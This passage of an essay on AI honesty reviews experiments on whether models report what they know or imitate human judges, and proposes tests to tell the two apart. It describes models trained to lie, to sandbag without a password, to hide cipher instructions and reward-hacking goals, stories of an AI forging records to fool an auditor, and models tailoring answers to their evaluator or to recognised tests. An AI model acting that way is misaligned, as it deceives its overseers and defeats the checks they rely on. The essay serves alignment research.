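One of Christiano's variations replaces the columns for skills with levels of difficulty. Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematical word problems. They sorted the questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and four other measures. They gave Llama-2-70b, an open language model, either easy or hard examples with correct answers, then tested it on hard questions.

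Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U),

where E is the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, H its accuracy after hard examples, and U its accuracy with no examples. If a model scored 50 per cent with no examples, 60 with hard ones and 58 with easy ones, the SGR would be 80 per cent.

The SGR was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. Ten easy examples in the prompt were often enough, and results were similar for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples must mostly have brought out knowledge it already had. Hase and colleagues also tried trivial questions in the same format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were, so the model had learned more than the task's format from them.

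The SGR was lower when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college-level science and mathematics questions, it was 74 per cent when the examples came from the eighth grade and 57 per cent when they came from the third grade. But a model that had learned to answer like someone who knows only third-grade science should have gained almost nothing, so the result is good evidence against that crude kind of human simulator. It is not evidence against a model that simulates a well-informed person, since well-informed people wrote the answer key. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions that people have reliably answered, and that the models may have seen some of these questions during pretraining.

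The experiments also give developers a reason to train only on questions people can check. Hase and colleagues assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On the college questions, training on easy examples with 10 per cent of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard examples with 20 per cent wrong. Developers might therefore avoid many of the label errors that reward simulating human judgement, while losing little accuracy.

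Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a statistical method from educational testing. Training on either easy or hard examples did not consistently improve results across the whole range, and generalisation from one level to another was often limited. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar failure in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained five models, each on problems of a different difficulty level, and tested them on an equal mix of all five levels. The models trained on the hardest levels did best, while those trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

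Neither result reveals much about honesty. Kordi and colleagues deliberately left human opinion out of their ratings, so their hard questions are the ones that models tend to get wrong. A model that fails on them may not know the answers, and a model that has practised only easy problems may lack the skill that harder ones need. In the vault case, by contrast, the predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond. The relevant questions are hard for people but easy for the network, and ratings by school grade or model accuracy identify few of these.

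### Models that fell back on a persona

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, came closer to distinguishing a model that lacks knowledge from one that has learned the wrong rule. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They fine-tuned each model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, in 69 pairings.

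To estimate what a model was capable of, they fine-tuned a copy on up to 650 correctly labelled examples of the new kind. They then computed

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the accuracy of the model trained only on the old kind of instruction, and T is the accuracy of the copy. LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on Python problems, judged answers about American history with 84 per cent accuracy. Its elicitation was 87 per cent, so the copy must have scored about 97.

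Results like this might suggest that the model had learned what it means to follow an instruction. Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicts with what people typically say. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed to get the reward. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured responses with common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

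The models' choices resembled those of a much simpler rule, which picks whichever response the original language model finds less surprising. LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples, slightly more often than it was right (66 per cent). The copies trained on the new kind of instruction were nearly perfect on most tests, and their performance hardly correlated with how well the original models generalised. Lack of ability therefore explains few of the failures, although Clymer and colleagues warn that training the copies may have taught them something new.

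Not all of these failures are human simulation. A labeller who reads an instruction that forbids capitals would mark the capitalised response wrong, whatever reward the instruction mentions, so a model that prefers that response is not predicting its labeller. It seems to favour what a person on the internet would write, and many people on the internet would want the $100. The test on misconceptions is harder to interpret because a labeller might share the misconception, in which case a model that imitates a person on the internet and one that simulates the labeller would choose the same response.

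It is unclear why the models learned this. Unsurprising responses may usually have been correct in training, which would have made surprise a useful clue. But models trained on data where this clue worked well were only slightly more likely to make the mistakes that relying on it would cause. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning draws on whatever features were common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable character. They say their evidence for this is weak, but the suggestion fits the experiments in which networks relied on the features that were easiest to read.

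Larger models did better when the new instructions were merely very different from the old ones, but no better on average when the tests were designed to expose a particular wrong rule. Other training methods helped a little. Clymer and colleagues measured each method's gain over choosing the less surprising response on 15 difficult pairings, as a share of what the model was capable of. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4 per cent, and the best method, which finds a direction in the model's activations, gained 12 per cent. Using the model's full ability on every test would have gained 48 per cent.

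A reward model also has to work in worse conditions than these averages reflect, because a network trained with it may learn to produce responses that the reward model misjudges. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model could do well on all of their tests by imitating human judgement, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model was a translator or a simulator of a careful person.

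### Telling a real diamond from a faked one

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a test for language models. Each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions, and the program then prints the greatest shine and greatest hardness found in the vault, along with a description of its contents. In one example, the protector changes the vault's code so that it always prints a diamond's shine and description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard.

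A model learns to predict the three measurements for 25,000 programs. The developers know that in 5,000 of these, built from simple actions, the measurements look right only if the diamond is there. The other 20,000 are built partly from more complicated actions. All three measurements look right in half of them, but the diamond is missing in a fifth of that half, and the developers don't know which programs those are. They have to make the model rank the real successes above the fake ones.

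The rules "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements will look right" both fit the 5,000 trusted programs perfectly. The second is the analogue of human simulation, except that it predicts what instruments will show instead of what a person will judge. Roger and colleagues compared several techniques with a model trained on the true labels, which serves as a ceiling on performance. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper describes them as well short of the ceiling in one place and close to it in another.

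A second dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to make a certain profit by a deadline. Sometimes it earns the money, and sometimes it plans to forge a bank website and transaction records to fool an auditor. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true labels. When trained on the true labels, the model could tell the two kinds of story apart almost perfectly. But probes trained on the trusted stories usually ranked the fake successes above the real ones.

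These probes had learned something other than the truth, but it isn't clear what. A probe that detected only whether the auditor would be satisfied should do about as well as guessing, because he is satisfied in both kinds of story. One that does much worse than guessing must be using another cue. Perhaps the auditor's findings were easier to predict when the AI had forged all the evidence. Roger and colleagues had also made some of the real profits sound suspicious by having the AI earn them through hacking or forgery.

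Ignorance explains more of the failures on a third dataset. The model had to judge whether a program was correct, given tests that an incorrect program could pass. The trusted programs had at most four lines. The models predicted the test results poorly, and even the model trained on true labels did badly. Roger and colleagues consider this the main reason every technique scored low. Without the comparison with true labels, the failure would have looked much like the one on the stories.

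The most promising technique looked for failed tampering. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, someone may have tried to fake a diamond and made a mistake. A probe trained to detect such inconsistencies did best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect there, and beat the simple methods on the diamond programs. Examples of visible tampering therefore helped to expose tampering that had fooled every measurement, although ARC argues that such examples would not necessarily teach a reporter to expose tampering that nobody can see. The technique depends on failed attempts that leave strong evidence. Two of the four datasets lack these, and a very capable system might rarely fail.

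Newer methods have trouble when researchers make the conditions more like the vault. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions. The tests include distracting features such as a claim's political leaning, training sets in which true and false statements are unequally common, and tasks that the model cannot do. Every existing method it tests does significantly worse under these conditions. The owner of a vault could easily face the last two, since she doesn't know how many plans involve tampering, and the predictor may sometimes not know whether the diamond is safe. An ideal method would be less confident about what the model doesn't know, so she could tell a guess from a report. The researchers put some hope in training several predictors without labels, in case at least one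 tracks the truth, and in combining these methods with training on easy questions.

### Training dishonest models to confess

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, began with models that were already dishonest. The study defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so each of its five settings needed evidence that the model knew the truth.

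| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Picks a wrong answer when the user intends harm | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password | Does mathematics like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems with the password |
| Secret instruction | Follows instructions written in a cipher but denies knowing of any | Carries out the instructions |
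| Hidden goal | Exploits flaws in reward models and conceals this | Sometimes reveals the goal when made to speak as another character |
| Role-play | Lies about a fact when its role encourages it | States the fact correctly without the pressure |

The researchers used no correct answers from these settings and instead trained the models on confessions about unrelated matters. In a typical example, a car-repair assistant has hidden instructions to play down dangerous faults. When a user asks whether it has any deceptive goals, it admits that it does. In other examples, the assistant tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal, then confesses when the driver asks whether the advice was honest.

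This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement did not come merely from the models forgetting how to lie. Because the confessions contained no answers to the test questions, the improvement must have come from knowledge the models already had. This experiment rules out ignorance more convincingly than any other on this question.

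The secret instructions come closest to Christiano's empty cell. In all the confessions, a person who could see the whole conversation could also see the misconduct, so the model might have learned to admit only what such a person would notice. Someone who couldn't read the cipher would notice nothing, yet with the best combination of training and prompting, the model was honest about its secret instructions roughly 80 per cent of the time. In one example it translated the instruction into plain English. Honesty had spread from misconduct that people could see to an instruction that they couldn't read. But the researchers knew the cipher, which only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, so the instructions were much less hidden from people than a predictor's knowledge might be.

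None of these models had learned to predict what its labellers would believe. The model that needs a password comes closest, because Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate a less capable model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when the password was missing. The best method recovered 58 per cent of the performance it showed with the password. But this model may not always have known that its answers were wrong. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, that message led it to say it had made an error in 77 per cent of the wrong solutions and in 40 per cent of the correct ones.

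The methods did worst on the model with a hidden goal. Honesty training made it reveal the goal 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for prompting. The model may not know its own goal the way it knows a fact, so some of the remaining failures may be ignorance rather than dishonesty. A developer who wants to know what an AI system is trying to do would be asking this kind of question, and would find the answer hardest to check.

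Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by quoting a model's answers back to it and asking whether they contained falsehoods. The average AUROC was 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. Even models trained to lie usually identified their lies in a new context, because nobody had trained them to defend those lies consistently. A human simulator would be harder to catch. Its false answers are the ones a person would believe, so if asked whether an answer was true, it would predict the person's judgement again and answer yes.

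## Observations that would settle the question

An experiment needs four things to distinguish a translator from a simulator of even a well-informed person: a predictor that demonstrably knows the answer, judges who get it wrong in ways researchers can predict, a source of truth independent of both, and a network that has never read honest answers to questions of that kind. The experiments with Noor's story, Bob's sums and the trained confessions each lack at least one of these.

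Christiano and colleagues also list these informal signs that a network knows an answer: the question has one clear meaning, the rival answers are far apart, and the fact matters to the network's own task. A chess program can meet these conditions. Suppose it gives up its queen because a pawn will then promote, but keeps the queen when researchers move the pawn back a square. Its play depends on whether the pawn will promote, so if a reporter says the pawn is harmless, the program's ignorance would not explain that answer.

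The judges' mistakes have to be predictable because otherwise nobody can say what a simulator would answer. Researchers could fit a model to the judges' answers and check that it predicts their mistakes on new questions. Such models already exist for chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Maia, a network that predicts the move a player of a given strength would make, whether or not it is the best move.

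Bhaskar and colleagues use a strong chess engine with plenty of time to search as their source of truth. An engine of the same kind as the predictor might misjudge the same positions. Exhaustive computation has settled every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers could use those positions as a check.

### Why games are better than French

Christiano's biggest concern about his translation experiment was that the model has already read text resembling honest answers about French. The model would have no such text for a subject that no person understands.

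*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* suggests training one model both to play Go and to answer questions in English, then fine-tuning it on questions about the game, such as "Is this group alive or dead?" and "Which piece breaks this ladder?" One kind of question would play the role that tone plays in the French experiment. The paper also suggests that the best way to avoid the problem might be a StarCraft player that explains its game without having read anything about StarCraft.

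Go and chess only partly remove the difficulty, because both have large literatures. Harini, Singh and colleagues note in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) that language models have read more about chess than most experts will in a lifetime. An invented game would be a cleaner test because it would have no literature.

The questions should also have definite answers, because explanations are hard to grade. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from LoGos, a language model that plays Go. LoGos described a move as stopping Black's attack and building a solid base, but a strong player would normally say that the move cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching. The model's description isn't exactly wrong, and the researchers classed it as ambiguous.

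Bhaskar and colleagues have built much of the necessary apparatus. Their system, QUEEN, connects a frozen chess network called Leela to a small language model with little or no chess training. They first trained the connection on questions a program could answer, such as which pieces can check the black king. They then trained the system on explanations written by a larger language model, leaving out any that contained illegal moves or mistakes. After this training, QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake in 73.9 per cent of tactical puzzles. A version that received the board as text instead of Leela's internal state did so in 9.7 per cent, so most of QUEEN's chess ability came from Leela. But no fallible person labelled the questions, so QUEEN's success does not show whether such a system would learn to report what Leela knows or to simulate human judgement.

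Harini and colleagues add human judgement to a similar design. Their system, LLAMIA, feeds a chess engine's internal states to a language model and trains it on several tasks, including imitating players of different strengths. Under time pressure, it makes the blunders that people make. It therefore has both a strong engine's view of a position and a good model of human error, though each task specifies which one to use. Researchers could fine-tune such a system without specifying this, using positions where weak players correctly judge who is winning, then ask it who is winning in positions that these players misjudge.

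Formally verified mathematics could provide similar cases. A model that has produced a machine-checked proof of a surprising theorem has good grounds for believing it, while judges who see only the statement may reject it. But language models were trained on a lot of honest mathematics, so the pretraining problem applies here too.

Laboratory measurements largely avoid that problem, because nobody can write down the result of an experiment before it is run. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. A researcher could likewise record a reporter's answers before anyone makes the measurement. It is difficult, however, to show that the predictor knew the result rather than guessed it.

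### Four tests

| What to measure | Expected if training favours translation | Expected if training favours simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on unlabelled cases where the judge is wrong | They match the truth | They match a fitted model of the judge, down to its particular mistakes |
| Cost of reading out truth and belief as predictors grow | Truth stays at least as cheap as belief | Truth becomes more expensive, while the cost of belief levels off |
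| Rate of systematic label errors at which the reporter switches rules | High, and steady as labels accumulate | Low, and falling as labels accumulate |
| Effect of editing the network's representation of the judge's belief | Its predictions about the judge change, but its answers do not | Both change |

#### Answers on unlabelled cases

A network that guesses will agree with a mistaken judge half the time if the questions have only two possible answers, but less often if they have more. Suppose the judges choose among ten moves, and the researchers test 200 positions where the fitted model predicts a particular bad choice. A translator should almost never make that choice, and a network that guesses would make it about 20 times. A simulator would make it about 160 times if the fitted model is right about the judges 80 per cent of the time.

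If the reporter repeats the judges' mistakes when the predictor's own play shows that it knew the right answer, that would count against the optimists' view that networks report what they know. True answers would count against the claim that training produces simulators of these judges. Other mistakes would support neither side.

The researchers should repeat the test with stronger players, because a reporter might simulate someone more thorough than the people who labelled its data. Chess engines now play better than any person, so even grandmasters can serve as fallible judges. If the reporter is right where all the grandmasters are wrong, but loses this advantage when it gets the board as text instead of the predictor's internal state, it is probably reading the predictor's conclusions.

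A single training run would not be enough, because the outcome can depend on the random seed. Harris and colleagues trained an arithmetic model nine times, changing only the seed, and in six of those runs the model learned to adjust its answers to a description of the evaluator. Even if all nine reporters in a test were translators, the training procedure could still produce simulators up to 28 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

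#### The cost of reading out truth and belief

This test would check ARC's argument that translation, unlike simulation, keeps getting more expensive as predictors grow. One way to measure the cost is to train a reporter on labels one at a time and record how well it predicts each label before seeing it. The total cost in bits is

C = Σ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the reporter gives to the i-th label after training on the earlier ones. If the reporter guesses on the first 100 yes-or-no labels and gives each of the next 900 a probability of 0.99, the cost is about 100 + 13 = 113 bits. A feature that is harder to read takes more labels to learn and so costs more.

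The researchers would measure C once with true labels and once with the judges' answers, using many cases where the two differ, and repeat this for predictors of several sizes. They should ask only about facts that the smallest predictor already knows. Otherwise the truth might seem harder to report in larger predictors only because the questions had become more difficult. Harini and colleagues have already tried LLAMIA with five versions of its chess engine that vary in strength, so a chess version of the test might not need new predictors.

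If reporting the truth became steadily harder for a network relative to reporting what people believe, optimists would have to explain why the trend should stop before truth became the harder of the two. If the relative difficulty stayed level or fell, ARC's growth argument would have no support over the range tested. However, an engine that has only learned to play well contains no model of people. To test whether an existing model of the judges makes them easy to simulate, researchers would need a predictor that also forecasts how people play.

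QUEEN suggests that learning to read an unfamiliar predictor can take a lot of training. When Bhaskar and colleagues left out the preliminary questions and trained the system only on the explanations, it scored 1.3 per cent on the puzzles. Even after seven rounds of training, the finished system played worse than Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting an expert network's knowledge into words.

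#### The error rate at which a reporter switches

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, however rare, every "robustly capable" network will simulate the evaluator. But a robustly capable network, as they define it, does as well as possible in every situation, and no real network does. This test would measure how high the evaluator's error rate can go before a real network switches from reporting what it knows to simulating the evaluator.

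The researchers should vary the number of labels as well as the error rate, because the two main accounts of inductive bias make different predictions. If networks favour simplicity, the error rate at which they switch from translating to simulating should fall as the number of labels grows. In the earlier invented example, where a simulator takes 50,000 more bits to specify than a translator, it falls from about 0.56 per cent with a million labels to about 0.04 per cent with ten million. If networks instead rely on whichever feature is most available, it should hardly change.

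*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports the first prediction. It reports that a student network outperforms a weaker teacher only when the training data are limited, and that with enough data the student matches the teacher.

Existing results also confirm that the type of error matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a program checked a model's answers during reinforcement learning. With accurate checking, the model was right on its first attempt 85.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 84.0 per cent when the checker accepted a random 20 per cent of wrong answers, and to 66.9 per cent when it instead accepted wrong answers whose relative error was below 1. The two faulty checkers may have made different numbers of mistakes, so the comparison isn't exact. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares data of similar accuracy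 and finds that a model's own biased errors do more harm than random ones.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small networks learned from a mixture of correct mathematics and a consistent but false alternative. They preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the mixture was false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent was false. These networks followed the majority, but a reporter could start simulating human judgement well before half its labels were wrong, because human errors cluster in particular kinds of case. People might mislabel only 1 per cent of all the vault's episodes and still mislabel nearly every episode with a good photograph in front of the camera. A network that follows the majority within each kind of case would learn that mistake.

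A reporter that learns one kind of mistake may be simulating its judges, or it may have added an exception to an otherwise honest rule. To tell the difference, researchers could train it on labels that contain one kind of mistake and test it on another kind that the same judges make. For example, they could train it on labels from chess players who overlook backward knight moves, then test it on pawn endings that those players misjudge. If the reporter copied only the knight mistakes, this would count against the pessimists' claim that systematic errors teach a network to model the judge. If it also misjudged the pawn endings as the players do, even though it had evaluated them correctly, this would count against the optimists.

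#### Editing the judge's belief

Researchers would first have to find where the network represents what the judge believes. They would then change that representation, leave the network's representation of the truth alone, and ask the question again. For a yes-or-no question, the effect is

E = P(yes | belief set to yes) − P(yes | belief set to no).

E should be near 0 for a translator and near 1 for a simulator that uses this representation. Changing the belief should also change the network's predictions of what the judge will say or do next. If it doesn't, the edit has failed to change the belief, and a value of E near 0 is not evidence of a translator. Edits of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

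Optimists would find it hard to explain a high E after training on error-free labels. A low E would count against the view that reporters reuse a predictor's model of people, provided the network's predictions about the judge did change. The reporter could still have built a separate model of the judge, so the researchers would also have to search the reporter for one.

Harris and colleagues have run a simpler version that changes the prompt but not the network's internal states. They trained a model to judge whether a user's sum was right, and each training prompt stated how readily the evaluator would reward agreement with a wrong sum. When the prompt described a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model endorsed wrong sums 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. It endorsed more wrong sums as the described evaluator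 became more lenient. The rewards taught the model to pay attention to the evaluator, so the result shows only that a network can learn to do this. To find out whether networks also learn it without such rewards, researchers would have to train a reporter without them and then vary the description.

### What a good result leaves open

Training may produce a reporter that translates what the predictor knows at one model size, but one that simulates human judgement at the next, once the predictor models people well enough that simulation is the easier rule to learn. No finite set of experiments can rule this out, so none can meet ARC's worst-case standard.

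A network that can recognise tests poses a further problem, even if it is not scheming. If it gives whatever answer its evaluator would accept, it will answer truthfully whenever it infers that the evaluator has an answer key, as researchers in these experiments do. It could therefore pass every behavioural test and still repeat human mistakes in ordinary use. The model trained by Harris and colleagues already adjusts its answers to a description of the evaluator, and a more capable model might identify the evaluator without one.

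Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by recording a reporter's answers in ordinary use and randomly choosing afterwards which ones to check, so the network cannot tell which questions will be checked. It may still infer that somebody could check its answers, which nobody could do for the questions that matter most. Measuring how difficult read-out is and editing internal representations depend less on how a network behaves when it recognises a test, which is a reason to use them alongside tests of its answers.

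### What a trend is worth

An empiricist can reply that every forecast about a new system relies on evidence from older systems, and that a trend across many model sizes is evidence even if it guarantees nothing. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks that if honesty extends to new kinds of knowledge, pessimists should eventually become less worried, and that such results would suggest quantities to track for early signs of trouble.

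A record of passes is a weak basis for confidence. Suppose five successive generations of networks all report what they know. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened in k trials as 1/(k + 2), which gives a one in seven chance that the next generation will simulate human judgement instead. The rule also assumes that the generations are interchangeable, which pessimists deny.

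We would learn more by measuring how much simpler it is to report what the predictor knows than to simulate human judgement. Suppose reporting takes 1,000 fewer bits than simulating, and the difference shrinks by 200 bits with each tenfold increase in the predictor's size. If that continued, the difference would disappear after five more tenfold increases, and developers would have some warning even though every reporter so far had passed. They should stop relying on honest answers well before then, because a few measurements cannot show whether the decline is speeding up.

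If the margin stayed level or widened over four or five tenfold increases in size, in several domains and with judges from beginners to experts, it would be reasonable to be about 90 per cent confident that translation would still work after the next tenfold increase. Confidence should fall towards even odds for systems three or four tenfold increases beyond the largest tested, or sooner if they were trained in a new way. A good result at one size in one game justifies confidence only about similar systems and similar questions.

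An unfavourable result could change opinions faster than a favourable one. If a large pretrained model was trained on error-free labels, was shown to know the answers, and still reproduced its human judges' specific mistakes in most training runs, human simulation would have been observed in practice. People who expect models to report what they know would have to identify what was unusual about that model before relying on the next one.
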